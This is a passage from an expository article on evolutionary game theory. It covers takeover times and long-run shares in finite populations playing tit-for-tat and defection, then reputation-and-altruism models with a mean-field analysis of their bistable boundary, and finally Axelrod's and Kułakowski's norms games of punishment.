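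The average duration is also the same in both directions. A lone defector that takes over a population of reciprocators needs 3,140 steps on average, although its chance of taking over is about 11 million times smaller than a lone reciprocator's. Antal and Scheuring explain this by reversing each successful history. A history that leads from one reciprocator to N reciprocators becomes one of equal length that leads from one defector to N defectors. The reversal multiplies its probability by the product of all the ratios g(i)/f(i), which is the same for every history. Long and short histories therefore keep their relative probabilities, so the whole distribution of durations is the same in both directions.

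Antal and Scheuring also evaluated their formula for some 50,000 random payoff tables at each population size from 2 to 100. They found no bistable games in which takeover was slower than drift, and conjectured that there are none. In very small populations the speedup is slight. With five agents playing four rounds, takeover takes 18.4 steps on average, compared with 20 under drift. Altrock and Traulsen (2008) found in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* that the effect of weak selection on the duration of a successful takeover depends on the payoffs only through a − b − c + d. Weak selection therefore shortens a takeover in bistable games, where this sum is always positive, and lengthens it in coexistence games, where it is negative.

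Under stronger selection, the time to takeover in a coexistence game grows exponentially with N. In the Hawk–Dove game, adding ten agents multiplies this time by almost nine. A takeover can still be likely. In one of Antal and Scheuring's examples, with a = 1, b = 4, c = 3 and d = 1, a lone newcomer in a large population has about a 75% chance of eventually taking over. In a bistable game, a takeover is unlikely, but it happens quickly when it does occur.

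### Switching between the two end states

Now suppose a newborn agent mutates to the other strategy with a small probability u. The homogeneous states are then no longer absorbing. If u is small enough, each mutant's strategy either dies out or takes over before the next mutant appears, so the population spends almost all its time in one homogeneous state or the other.

Let ρT be the chance that one reciprocator takes over a population of defectors, and ρD the chance that one defector takes over a population of reciprocators. At each birth, the population starts a successful switch out of all-defect with probability uρT and out of all-tit-for-tat with probability uρD. Over a long time it must make equally many switches in each direction, give or take one, so

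(time in all-tit-for-tat) × uρD = (time in all-defect) × uρT

The mutation rate cancels, so the ratio of the two times is ρT/ρD. The formula for φ(i) gives ρT as 1 divided by the sum of the products q(k), and ρD as q(N − 1) divided by the same sum. The ratio is therefore 1/q(N − 1), which is the product of f(i)/g(i) over every mixed composition, from 1 to N − 1 reciprocators. *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) proves that this reasoning becomes exact as u goes to zero and extends it to any number of strategies.

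For 100 agents playing four rounds at w = 1, the product is about 1.1 × 10⁷, so the population spends about 11 million times as long in all-tit-for-tat as in all-defect. This ratio depends on how hard each state is to leave. A lone reciprocator takes over only 0.23% of the time, so it takes 435 of them on average to end a period of defection, but it takes almost five billion lone defectors to end a period of reciprocity. If one birth in 10,000 produces a newcomer, a period of defection lasts about 43,500 generations and a period of reciprocity nearly 500 billion.

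This calculation assumes that both kinds of mutation are equally common. If they are not, each takeover probability must be multiplied by its own mutation rate. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, show that a large enough imbalance between the rates can reverse any advantage in the game, however rare mutations are. At w = 1, mutations towards defection would have to be 11 million times as common as the reverse to overcome reciprocity's advantage. At w = 0.01, that advantage is only 3.7 to one in the same population, so it is enough for mutations towards defection to be four times as common.

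### Stochastic stability and the waiting time

Economists reached similar conclusions using stochastic stability, a concept Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced in 1990. Young applied it to games in 1993, as did Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob in separate work. In the simplest version, agents choose the best response to what the others are doing but occasionally make mistakes. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it does not fall to zero as the error rate approaches zero.

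The stable state is the one that takes more simultaneous mistakes to leave. The population leaves all-defect when enough agents err at once to push the share of reciprocators past x*, and it leaves all-tit-for-tat when enough err to push the share of defectors past 1 − x*. As errors become rarer, the exit that needs more of them becomes vanishingly unlikely relative to the other. In a large population, tit-for-tat is therefore stochastically stable if x* is below one half. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called a strategy that meets this condition risk-dominant, meaning that it earns a higher payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy.

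In the Moran process with rare mutation, the risk-dominant strategy also prevails in the long run under weak selection, but not always under strong selection. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) give an example in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and changes it after P or S. In their version of the game, a cooperator loses c and its partner gains b. Win-stay, lose-shift is risk-dominant against always-defect if b/c is above 3, which is enough for it to prevail under weak selection. Under strong selection, b/c must exceed about 3.6.

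Fudenberg and Imhof note that in the Moran process, one mutant can set off a switch between homogeneous states. A population of fixed size can therefore spend some of its time in every homogeneous state, and how much it spends in each depends on its size. In their example with three strategies, each stable against rare newcomers, a population of 10 spends 72% of its time in the first homogeneous state and 22% in the third. A population of 50 spends 8% in the first and 92% in the third.

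The population may take too long to reach its long-run state for that state to matter in practice. In one example, 100 agents play four rounds, respond to one another simultaneously and err independently 1% of the time. If they all start as defectors, 20 of them must err in the same round before tit-for-tat becomes the best response for the rest, which happens about once in 4 × 10¹⁹ rounds. At one round per second, that would take around 90 times the age of the universe.

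Larger populations favour one strategy more strongly in the long run but take longer to switch to it. In the Moran process with 1,000 agents, the long-run ratio in favour of tit-for-tat rises to about 10⁷⁵, but some 14 trillion lone reciprocators fail, on average, before one takes over. Over a realistic time, such a population will stay in whichever state its starting share led to, so the basins of attraction, rather than stochastic stability, predict the outcome.

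A population can reach its long-run behaviour if agents interact locally or if its history is very long. In Glenn Ellison's model, which Fudenberg and Imhof discuss, agents on a ring respond only to their two nearest neighbours, and a single mutant is enough to start the spread of the risk-dominant strategy. An example of a very long history is the partnership between seed plants and root fungi, which Levin and Loch-Temzelides (2025) model as a coordination game in *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature*. They compare the model with an evolutionary reconstruction covering about 3,000 species, in which biologists measure transitions per million years. In the model, plants abandon and re-establish the partnership several times but can keep it for most of the time. On that timescale, it makes sense to predict the share of time spent in each state.

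### Adding unconditional cooperators

In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) added a third strategy, always-cooperate, to always-defect and tit-for-tat, and followed finite populations under selection and mutation. With all three strategies present, always-defect is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that only always-defect earns more against itself than either of the others earns against it. The population still cycled from always-defect to tit-for-tat, then to always-cooperate, and back to always-defect, rather than settling on defection as theory for infinite populations would suggest. Averaged over time, the population could even be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat.

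With the payoffs used so far, reciprocators and unconditional cooperators earn exactly the same when no defectors are present, so one can replace the other by drift. Once the reciprocators are gone, nothing restrains defectors. The table gives the chance that one newcomer takes over a population of 100 at w = 1.

| Residents | Newcomer | Four rounds | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | Tit-for-tat | 0.23% | 4.2% |
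| Tit-for-tat | Always-cooperate | 1% | 1% |
| Always-cooperate | Always-defect | 41% | 41% |

In the two-strategy model with four rounds, a lone defector had only a one in five billion chance of ending a period of reciprocity. With the third strategy added, a lone unconditional cooperator has a one in a hundred chance of ending it. Fudenberg and Imhof's method uses these probabilities to calculate the share of time that the population spends in each homogeneous state if all mutations are rare and equally likely.

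| Rounds | Agents | All-defect | All-tit-for-tat | All always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 80.6% | 19.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 24.9% | 68.1% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 100 | 18.6% | 79.5% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 57.4% | 42.5% | 0.1% |

A third strategy that rarely fills the population thus turns an 11-million-to-one advantage for tit-for-tat into a four-to-one disadvantage. Each unconditional cooperator that appears in an all-tit-for-tat population has a 1/N chance of taking over by neutral drift, so the ratio of time in all-tit-for-tat to time in all-defect is close to N times ρT. Tit-for-tat prevails if a lone reciprocator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than it would be under neutral drift. In the ten-round game, this is true at N = 100 but not at N = 1,000, so defection is more common in the larger population.

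The extreme case in which the population spends all its time playing tit-for-tat fits this rule. In a very long game the loss in the first round hardly matters, so b is almost equal to d. Antal and Scheuring show that when the two are equal, the chance that a lone tit-for-tat player takes over the population falls only as 1/√N, so N times this chance grows without limit as N increases.

García and Traulsen object that the choice of strategies favours cooperation. Two of the three strategies cooperate fully with their own kind, so if payoffs had no effect, the population would still spend two thirds of its time in cooperative states. By that standard, 81% cooperation in the ten-round game with 100 agents is a modest gain. They therefore studied all eight deterministic strategies that specify a first move and a reply to each of the partner's last moves. When all mutations were equally likely,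 tit-for-tat was still the most common strategy over a wide range of selection intensities. When a mutation could change only one of the three instructions, always-defect overtook tit-for-tat at a much lower intensity. Under that limit, tit-for-tat can become always-cooperate in one mutation, but always-defect needs two to become tit-for-tat.

Mistakes are a more serious problem for tit-for-tat. After one slip, two tit-for-tat players can retaliate against each other for many rounds, while an always-cooperate player ignores the slip. Always-cooperate then has an advantage over tit-for-tat and no longer depends on drift. Imhof and colleagues (2007) studied an infinitely repeated game with rare errors. They found that large populations spend essentially all their time in tit-for-tat if the only other strategy is always-defect, but in always-defect if always-cooperate is also available.

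Adding win-stay, lose-shift restores cooperation if b/c exceeds 2, because this strategy recovers from errors and exploits unconditional cooperators. Tit-for-tat never prevails, but without it b/c would have to be at least 3. The outcome changes abruptly with b/c. In numerical results for 10,000 agents, the population spends 92% of its time in always-defect at b/c = 2, but 97% in win-stay, lose-shift at b/c = 2.5.

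Cycles do not require rare mutation. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) finds them using differential equations for the same three strategies, with a small deduction from tit-for-tat's payoff for its complexity. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) develops a theory of cycles sustained by chance fluctuations in large but finite populations. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that more frequent mutation can help cooperation.

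With always-cooperate in the population, the cooperative end state can be any mixture of reciprocators and unconditional cooperators, and selection does not change the mixture until defectors appear. In a large population playing four rounds without errors, each agent in the mixture earns 12, while a rare defector earns 8 from each reciprocator and 20 from each unconditional cooperator. Defectors therefore fail to spread as long as more than two thirds of the population are reciprocators. For ten rounds the limit is five ninths. All-defect still repels small numbers of either cooperative type, so there are still two lasting kinds of behaviour, but drift can take the share of reciprocators below the limit without any visible change in how agents act.

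Whether a simulation shows two end states or a cycle depends on how long it runs. In the ten-round game with 100 agents and one newcomer every 100 generations, each period of all-tit-for-tat lasts 20,000 generations on average. A simulation that stops after 2,000 generations would usually show a stable cooperative state.

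## Altruism and reputation: a model that ends in all-cooperate or all-defect

A tit-for-tat player reacts only to what its current partner did last. People also act on what they have heard about a partner, and how others have treated them affects how they treat the next person. Krzysztof Kułakowski and Przemysław Gawroński modelled these two influences. They took only the names of the four possible outcomes from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents receive no payoffs and don't copy better-scoring neighbours, so any bistability cannot come from a payoff matrix.

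In the original version, Kułakowski and Gawroński (2009), in *To cooperate or to defect?*, gave each agent i an altruism ε_i between −1/2 and 1/2 and a reputation W_i between 0 and 1, which everyone knows. When i meets j, it cooperates with probability

P(i, j) = ε_i + W_j

Sums below 0 count as 0, and sums above 1 count as 1. An agent with an altruism of 0.2 therefore cooperates in 70% of its games with partners whose reputation is 0.5, and in all games with partners whose reputation is 0.8 or more. After each game, an agent's reputation moves halfway to 1 if it cooperated and halfway to 0 if it defected, so a single defection lowers even a perfect reputation to 0.5. The latest act makes up half of the reputation, the one before it a quarter, and so on.

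### Fixed altruism: cooperators and defectors coexist

In Kułakowski and Gawroński's 2009 model, each agent's altruism is fixed. They drew it at random from the whole range for 1,000 agents, started every reputation at 0.5 and had random pairs play five million games. Cooperators and defectors coexisted. Agents with positive altruism mostly ended up in mutual cooperation, and agents with negative altruism mostly in mutual defection. Altruists did well because their willingness to cooperate earned them a reputation that led others to cooperate with them.

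All-cooperate could not have lasted, because an agent with an altruism of −0.2 defects in a fifth of its games even if all its partners have perfect reputations. All-defect could not have lasted either, because an agent with an altruism of 0.2 cooperates in a fifth of its games even if all its partners have a reputation of zero.

Kułakowski and Gawroński also argued, incorrectly, that an agent who cooperates in fewer than half of its games must keep losing reputation, so that agents with negative altruism end with a reputation of 0 and those with positive altruism with a reputation of 1. Under the model's rules, the reputation W of an agent that cooperates with probability p changes by (p − W)/2 per game on average. An agent with a reputation of 0.1 that cooperates 30% of the time therefore gains reputation, and its average reputation settles at 0.3, its own rate of cooperation.

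If reputations in the population are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that rate is 1/2 + ε − ε²/2 for positive altruism and 1/2 + ε + ε²/2 for negative altruism. Average reputations should then rise smoothly from 0.125 for the least altruistic agents to 0.875 for the most altruistic. A follow-up study, *Altruism and reputation* (Gawroński, Krawczyk and Kułakowski, 2009), is consistent with this range, since it plots outcomes for agents with average reputations from about 0.1 to 0.9. It also reports a correlation of about 0.06 between altruism and reputation. This is presumably their covariance, which the formula puts at 0.07, because a correlation coefficient would be far higher.

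The cut-offs at 0 and 1 keep the mixture stable. If everyone's reputation suddenly rises by 0.1, agents who were already certain to cooperate with some partners cannot become more likely to cooperate with them. Average cooperation therefore rises by less than 0.1, and reputations fall back. *Collapse of cooperation and corruption in a mathematical model within game theory* (Jarynowski, 2019) describes the same return to the old level after a temporary increase in cooperation.

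Favouritism does not make the population uniform either. Gawroński and colleagues split 300 agents into two equal groups and made them more willing to cooperate within their own group. With the strongest bias they tried, one of their two community-detection methods found two clusters of 69 to 78 cooperating agents each. The remaining half of the population, which had lower altruism, was in neither cluster.

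The evidence on sparse networks is weaker. Kułakowski and Gawroński found a less clear separation between cooperators and defectors when only a tenth of all possible pairs could play, but they ran that simulation for 500,000 games instead of five million. Kułakowski, Krawczyk and Gawroński label a plot of this kind "a short time or a sparse network" in their lecture slides, *Altruism and reputation*, so the missing links may not be the only cause.

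### Letting altruism change

Jarynowski, Gawroński and Kułakowski (2011), in *How the competitive altruism leads to bistable homogeneous states of cooperation*, added to the model the fact that people learn from how others treat them. Their title refers to a theory in which people compete to be seen as altruistic because others prefer altruistic partners. The model captures only part of that theory. It includes a feedback loop in which agents who experience cooperation become more willing to cooperate, but agents cannot choose or refuse partners, and every pair is equally likely to meet.

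They tried three sets of rules. In option A, an agent's altruism moves a fraction x of the way towards 1/2 if its partner cooperates, or towards −1/2 if its partner defects. With x = 0.1, altruism changes more slowly than reputation, which moves halfway each time. They justify the difference by saying that people revise their opinion of someone faster than their general attitude to others.

Option B follows the sociologist Thomas Scheff's theory of pride and shame. Two agents who cooperate with each other become more altruistic, by the same formula as in option A. An agent who cooperates with a defector feels humiliated and becomes less altruistic. A defector's altruism stays the same, whatever its partner does.

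Option C keeps altruism fixed and changes the reputation rule. An agent's reputation moves towards 1 or 0 by a fraction equal to a constant z times its partner's reputation, so how it treats a disreputable partner hardly affects its own reputation. This is a simple form of indirect reciprocity, in which agents earn help from third parties by how they treat others.

The table gives the results for 1,000 agents from a neutral start, with an average altruism of zero. The figures for options A and B come from 1,000 simulated populations, each playing 100,000 games, or about 200 per agent.

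| Option | What changes altruism | What changes reputation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The partner's act | Own act | All-cooperate in 48% of runs, otherwise all-defect |
| B | The partner's act, but only if the agent cooperated | Own act | All-cooperate in 88% of runs, all-defect in 12% |
| C | Nothing | Own act, weighted by the partner's reputation | A lasting mixture that leans towards cooperation |

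Under option A, swapping cooperation and defection leaves the rules unchanged, so a neutral start should lead to each end state half the time. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so 48% is consistent with an even split.

Jarynowski and colleagues also varied the initial average altruism. Every population ended in all-defect when they lowered it by 0.1, and in all-cooperate when they raised it by 0.1. Drift could also produce an even split between the two outcomes, but it would not make the outcome depend so sharply on the starting level of altruism.

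Both end states are absorbing as well as attracting because of the cut-offs. Once every agent's altruism and every possible partner's reputation add up to at least 1, nobody ever defects again. Reputations then rise slowly towards 1 and altruism towards 1/2. The reverse happens when all the sums are at or below 0. Agents do not all move towards an end state together. After 10,000 games, or about 20 per agent, one population had split into a group with good reputations and a group with bad ones, and the group with good reputations then slowly took over.

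The all-defect state is different under option B because two defectors don't change each other's altruism. Each agent's altruism therefore stays where it was when cooperation died out. From a neutral start, altruism averaged −0.15 and varied widely between agents, whereas in all-cooperate every agent reached the maximum of 0.5.

For option B, the paper gives three starting ranges: −0.5 to 0.3, −0.4 to 0.4 and −0.3 to 0.5. It labels them as ranges of reputation, but they must be ranges of altruism, because reputation cannot be negative and, according to the text, all agents started with the same reputation. The ranges have averages of −0.1, 0 and 0.1. On this reading, the first range always led to all-defect and the third always to all-cooperate.

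### Where the boundary lies

Jarynowski and colleagues report that the outcome under option A depends on the starting averages of reputation and altruism, W̄ and ε̄. The two end states are about equally likely on the line

W̄ + ε̄ = 1/2

Populations that start above the line end in all-cooperate and those that start below it end in all-defect, except in a zone about 0.1 wide around the line, where the chance of all-cooperate rises continuously from 0 to 1. The line is a natural guess for the boundary because it contains the starting points from which agents cooperate in half of their first games.

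The paper offers no analytic check of this line. The following calculation, which is not from the paper, uses a mean-field equation for each of the two averages. If p is the average chance of cooperating, the expected changes per game played by each agent are

ΔW = (p − W)/2

Δε = x(p − 1/2 − ε)

As long as no pair reaches a cut-off, p = ε + W, and the equations become

ΔW = ε/2

Δε = x(W − 1/2)

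The model is in balance when reputation W is 1/2 and altruism ε is 0. Reputation rises when altruism is above 0 and altruism rises when reputation is above 1/2, with the reverse below those values, so a population that is above or below both values moves further away from balance. A population that is above one value and below the other first moves towards the balance point, and its exact mix of altruism and reputation determines which side it leaves on. The balance point is called a saddle point because it attracts along one line and repels in other directions. This line is the boundary between the two basins of attraction.

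To find that line, write it as ε = m(W − 1/2). A population stays on it only if Δε = mΔW, which means x(W − 1/2) = m²(W − 1/2)/2. Hence m² = 2x. The positive root gives the line along which populations move away, and the negative root gives the boundary:

ε = −√(2x) (W − 1/2)

This is exactly the reported line for x = 1/2, but for x = 0.1, the value Jarynowski and colleagues used, the slope is −0.45 instead of −1.

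| Average starting reputation | Altruism needed on the reported line | Calculated for x = 0.1 | Calculated for x = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.09 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.18 | −0.4 |

The slope differs because reputation and altruism change at different speeds. Each game erases half of an agent's old reputation but, at x = 0.1, only a tenth of its old altruism. A good starting reputation therefore fades within a few games and makes up for less of a shortfall in altruism than the reported line implies. When both change at the same speed, starting reputation and starting altruism count equally.

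The paper gives figures only for starts with an average reputation of 1/2, where the two lines cross, so we cannot use these results to distinguish them. Rerunning the model with x = 0.1 and a different starting average reputation would settle the matter. For example, if every agent starts with a reputation of 0.9 and an altruism of −0.3, the sum is 0.6, so the reported rule predicts all-cooperate. But according to the equations, average reputation falls to 1/2 after about three games per agent, when altruism is still about −0.24. In the paper's simulations, populations that started at a reputation of 1/2 with an average altruism of only −0.1 all ended in defection.

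Average equations work best when learning steps are small and runs are not too long. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) compared a similar calculation with simulations of two players who repeat actions that give them more than they aspire to. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, the average equations lead to a rest point where each player cooperates 37% of the time. Simulated players who learned in small steps were still close to that point after two million rounds, but with large steps, nearly all pairs had settled on mutual cooperation after 512 rounds.

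Reputation moves in large steps here, but the averages cover 1,000 agents, so most of the randomness cancels out. The equations for the averages also hold when agents differ from one another, provided that no pair reaches a cut-off. But if altruism and reputation are both spread evenly over their full ranges, a quarter of all pairs are beyond a cut-off. Allowing for this in the same calculation changes the slope at x = 0.1 from −0.45 to −0.33, which is even further from the reported line, and leaves the slope at x = 1/2 at −1.

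The 2019 paper by Jarynowski supports the calculation for equal speeds. It sets both speeds to 1/2, uses populations of 100 to 1,000 agents and plots the outcome for the full range of starting values. The diagonal where reputation and altruism add up to 1/2 separates the two end states, as the equations predict. Jarynowski and colleagues wrote in 2011 that a larger x only speeds up the process, but if the calculation is right, a larger x also rotates the boundary between the end states.

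The reported width of the blurred zone is plausible. With altruism drawn from −0.4 to 0.4, the average of 1,000 draws has a standard error of 0.007. Chance in the early games adds a little more, for a combined standard deviation of roughly 0.01. The chance of all-cooperate should then rise from almost 0 to almost 1 within about six standard deviations, or 0.07, and the cut-offs widen the zone somewhat. Jarynowski found that this chance follows the cumulative curve of a normal distribution near the border, as it should if many small random effects add up. The width should shrink in proportion to 1/√N, as it does for tit-for-tat, so the zone would be about 0.01 wide with 100,000 agents.

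Jarynowski used the model to discuss corruption in Moldova and argued that a large enough temporary rise in cooperation could shift a whole society to lasting trust. That conclusion depends on the altruism rule, because with fixed altruism the same rise fades. The paper does not fit either version to data.

### Why options B and C favour cooperation

Under option B, an agent's altruism changes only if the agent cooperates, which happens with probability p. The average change in altruism is therefore p times what it is under option A:

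Δε = x p (W − 1/2)

Altruism changes fastest when cooperation is common. In a population with a reputation of 0.7 and an altruism of 0.2, p is 0.9 and altruism rises by 0.018 per game. In a population equally far from balance on the other side, with a reputation of 0.3 and an altruism of −0.2, p is 0.1 and altruism falls by only 0.002 per game. This may be why option B favours cooperation, since altruism rises faster as cooperation spreads and falls more slowly as cooperation declines.

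It doesn't fully explain the 88%, however. At W = 1/2 and ε = 0 the change is still zero, so a population of identical agents that starts there has no bias in either direction. The bias at the neutral start must come from differences between agents. Averaging the rule over all pairs at the balance point, again without cut-offs, gives

Δε̄ = x[2 cov(ε, W) − var(ε)]

where cov is the covariance and var the variance. All agents start with the same reputation, so the covariance is zero and average altruism at first falls slightly. Within a few games, altruistic agents have earned better reputations and the covariance approaches the variance of altruism. The change is then close to x times that variance, which is positive. In other words, altruism changes only in games where an agent cooperates, and the agents who cooperate most are also the ones whom others treat best.

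For altruism spread evenly from −0.4 to 0.4, the push is about 0.005 per game. After a few games per agent, it outweighs the random error of 0.007 in the population's starting altruism, so most neutral starts move towards cooperation. As the population grows, the random error shrinks but the push stays the same, so if this explanation is right, more than 88% of neutral starts should end in all-cooperate in a population of 10,000.

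Option C has a similar bias towards cooperation. When agent i plays agent j, i's reputation changes by zW_j(p − W_i) on average. If average altruism is zero and no pair reaches a cut-off, the average change over all pairs is z times the variance of reputation, which is never negative. This is because agents cooperate more with reputable partners, and games with those partners count most towards their own reputation. Jarynowski and colleagues also observed an extra bias that was always towards cooperation, even when they started with an average altruism of −0.1. But because altruism is fixed, some agents keep defecting occasionally and others keep cooperating occasionally, and all the simulated populations settled at practically the same average reputation.

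### Bistability in other models of reputation

Models of indirect reciprocity usually have a single long-run level of reputation. In the standard version, observers label each agent good or bad according to a social norm, which may depend on whom the agent helped or refused. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) proves that reputations converge to a unique equilibrium under five common norms, whether agents share one public record or each form their own opinions. The proof holds strategies fixed while reputations settle, much as option C holds altruism fixed. Options A and B have a second end state only because the willingness to cooperate also changes.

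Reputation can produce a tipping point by itself if agents interact in groups. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied games in which three players decide whether to contribute to a common pool, and observers take the other two players' reputations into account when judging each player. They found 128 combinations of norm and strategy that sustain high cooperation even when cooperating brings little benefit. All 128 require a player to contribute when both others are good, and a good player to refuse when exactly one of the others is bad.

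Twelve of these combinations have a second equilibrium, in which almost everyone has a bad reputation and defects. Their norms make it hard for a bad player to regain a good reputation when good players are scarce. If the share of good players starts below the tipping point, the population moves to this second equilibrium even though nobody changes strategy.

*Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines payoffs with reputation in a model of 10,000 agents on a square lattice. Each agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. The payoffs are T = 1 + b, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −b, so b is the gain from defecting. Agents learn by trial and error which action serves them best. They judge an action by their own payoff if their neighbours have bad reputations, and give more weight to the neighbours' average payoff if those reputations are good. Cooperation raises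 an agent's reputation and defection lowers it.

The population reached full cooperation for b up to 0.42 and full defection for large b. Between these ranges, runs that differed only in their random starts ended in different states. At b = 0.47, some runs ended in full defection and others settled at about 80% cooperation. In the latter, clusters of cooperators survived an early wave of defection and then grew.

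Zhao and colleagues checked this with a pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbours share the same behaviour. A cooperator gives up b but adds (1 + b)/4 to its neighbours' average payoff. If r is the average reputation of the neighbours on a scale from 0 to 1, cooperation is worthwhile when

r > 4b/(1 + 5b)

At b = 0.45 the neighbours' reputation must exceed 0.55. The equations give two stable branches and a transition near b = 0.45, close to the transition in the simulations. One step in the derivation is doubtful because it assumes that what agents have learned keeps up with changes in their neighbourhood, yet the justification given is that they learn slowly. The agreement with the simulations is therefore better evidence that there are two branches than that the approximation captures how agents learn.

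### Two players who make mistakes

The cut-offs in the Kraków model make some behaviour certain, and this is what allows a population to lock into a uniform state. Jarynowski and Kułakowski (2012), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, replaced them with a smooth curve. They set altruism to zero, so that an agent cooperates with a partner of reputation W with probability

P = {1 + tanh[a(W − 1/2)]}/2

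This is the same S-shaped curve as the Fermi function, and its steepness a controls how reliably agents respond to reputation. At a = 0, they cooperate with probability 1/2 whatever their partner's reputation. As a grows, they become certain to cooperate with partners whose reputation is above 1/2 and to defect against those below, so 1/a measures how often they make mistakes.

In *Which activation function of cooperation describes human behavior?*, Jarynowski (2016) explored this rule for pairs of agents who play only each other. Altruism stays at zero, so the two end states now come from the steep response to reputation. When *a* is below about 5, both agents switch often and more or less at random. Around 5, a pair usually cooperates or defects together for a while and then switches. Between 5 and about 25, a pair that has settled on a common strategy keeps it for a long time. Above 25,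 nothing seems to change after the first few games.

In a third pattern, the two agents take turns cooperating and defecting. This happens when the curve is very steep and one agent's reputation starts above 1/2 while the other's starts below. The agent with the higher reputation defects, and its partner cooperates. Their reputations then swap sides of 1/2, so they swap roles in the next game and in every game after that. If starting reputations are random, half of all pairs alternate this way, a quarter always cooperate, and a quarter always defect.

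Jarynowski found that at moderate steepness the alternating pairs die out exponentially. The rate follows from the rules. Each round halves one agent's reputation and moves the other's halfway to 1, which brings an alternating pair to 1/3 and 2/3 whatever their starting values. At those reputations, each agent departs from the pattern with probability 1/(1 + exp(a/3)). If only one departs, both cooperate or both defect, and their reputations end up on the same side of 1/2. In a pair that cooperates, both reputations are close to 1, so each agent defects with a much smaller probability, 1/(1 + exp(a)). The table gives the average waiting times calculated from these two expressions.

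| Steepness a | Games until alternation breaks | Games until the first mistake in a cooperating pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 75 |
| 10 | 15 | 11,000 |
| 25 | 2,100 | 36 billion |

These times explain the regimes Jarynowski observed. At a = 5, alternation disappears almost at once, and even cooperating pairs make a mistake every 75 games or so, often enough that we can see them change behaviour. At a = 10, alternation is gone within a few dozen games, while cooperation lasts for thousands. At a = 25, alternation also outlasts a simulation of a few hundred games, so it looks permanent. A longer simulation would therefore move the upper limit of the middle regime to a higher a, but it would affect the limit near a = 5 much less.

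With a smooth curve, neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection is absorbing for any finite a. Because the rule treats cooperation and defection alike, a pair spends half its time near each outcome in the long run. In other models, mistakes can favor one outcome. In one of the games that Izquierdo and colleagues simulated, two learners who each started with a 90% chance of cooperating locked into mutual cooperation about 70% of the time and into mutual defection about 30% of the time. When the players occasionally chose the wrong action, mutual defection came to dominate. One accidental defection was enough to break up cooperation, but a pair could leave mutual defection only if both players happened to cooperate in the same round.

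## Punishing norm breakers: equations compared with simulations

A tit-for-tat player can respond to a defection only by defecting. If agents can instead fine a defector, they can discourage defection and still cooperate with everyone else. But punishing usually lowers the punisher's own payoff, so each agent does better by leaving it to others. Models of punishment therefore have to track who punishes as well as who cooperates.

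### Axelrod's norms game

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), Axelrod simulated a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which 20 agents choose whether to defect and whether to punish defectors. A defector gains 3 and every other agent loses 1. Before each opportunity to defect, an agent learns S, the probability that any given other agent would see the defection. The agent defects if S is below its boldness. Each agent that sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. When an agent punishes a defector, the defector loses 9 and the punisher loses 2.

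Each agent has a boldness and a vengefulness, which the program sets at random at the start. Both traits take one of eight values from 0 to 1. In each generation, every agent gets four opportunities to defect. Agents whose total payoff is at least one standard deviation above the average then leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Mutation changes about one trait per generation across the whole population.

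Suppose every agent has the same vengefulness V. Before any punishment, defecting puts an agent 4 points ahead of the others, since it gains 3 and they each lose 1. The defector can expect to lose 19 × 9 × SV = 171SV points from being punished, while each of the others can expect to lose 2SV from punishing it. The defector's net advantage is therefore 4 − 169SV, which is positive when SV is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. Punishing puts an agent behind, because each time it punishes, it loses 2 points and lowers the average payoff of the other 19 agents by only about half a point.

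These payoffs create a feedback loop. When more agents defect, vengeful agents lose more by punishing them and leave fewer copies, which makes defecting safer. Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations. Boldness fell first, while punishment was still common. Vengefulness then declined because punishing brought no benefit, and once vengefulness was close to zero, boldness could rise again.

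The five runs ended at different points in this sequence. Two ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two with little of either, and one with low boldness and moderate vengefulness. Axelrod concluded that the norm eventually collapses whatever the starting conditions. If so, the game has only one attracting state and is not bistable.

### How a second stable state appears

Krzysztof Kułakowski, who co-developed the altruism and reputation model, also left payoffs out of his version of the norms game. Kułakowski (2008), in *The norm game in a mean-field society*, divided the population into a share z who break the norm, a share y who obey it and punish those who break it, and a share x of bystanders, who obey it but do not punish. Agents can become norm breakers or punishers only from the bystander group. The shares change according to

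dz/dt = ax − bzy

dy/dt = xz − cyz

Temptation turns bystanders into norm breakers at rate a, and punishment turns norm breakers back into bystanders at a rate set by b. Bystanders who see the norm broken become punishers, and the rate of this change sets the unit of time. Punishers give up because of the cost of punishing, c.

If punishers and norm breakers are both present, the two equations balance when the share of norm breakers, z, equals ac/b. For a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0.3, 15% of the population break the norm, 65% punish and 20% are bystanders. As the cost c rises, the share of norm breakers rises in proportion and reaches 100% at c = 2. Above that, the only stable state is one in which everyone breaks the norm.

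This change is a transcritical bifurcation, in which two steady states meet and exchange stability. The mixed state is stable below c = 2 and the all-break state above it, so the two are never stable together. Norm breaking therefore increases gradually with the cost of punishing and falls again if the cost falls. Kułakowski also found that the population settles very slowly near the bifurcation, so a short simulation there could give a misleading result.

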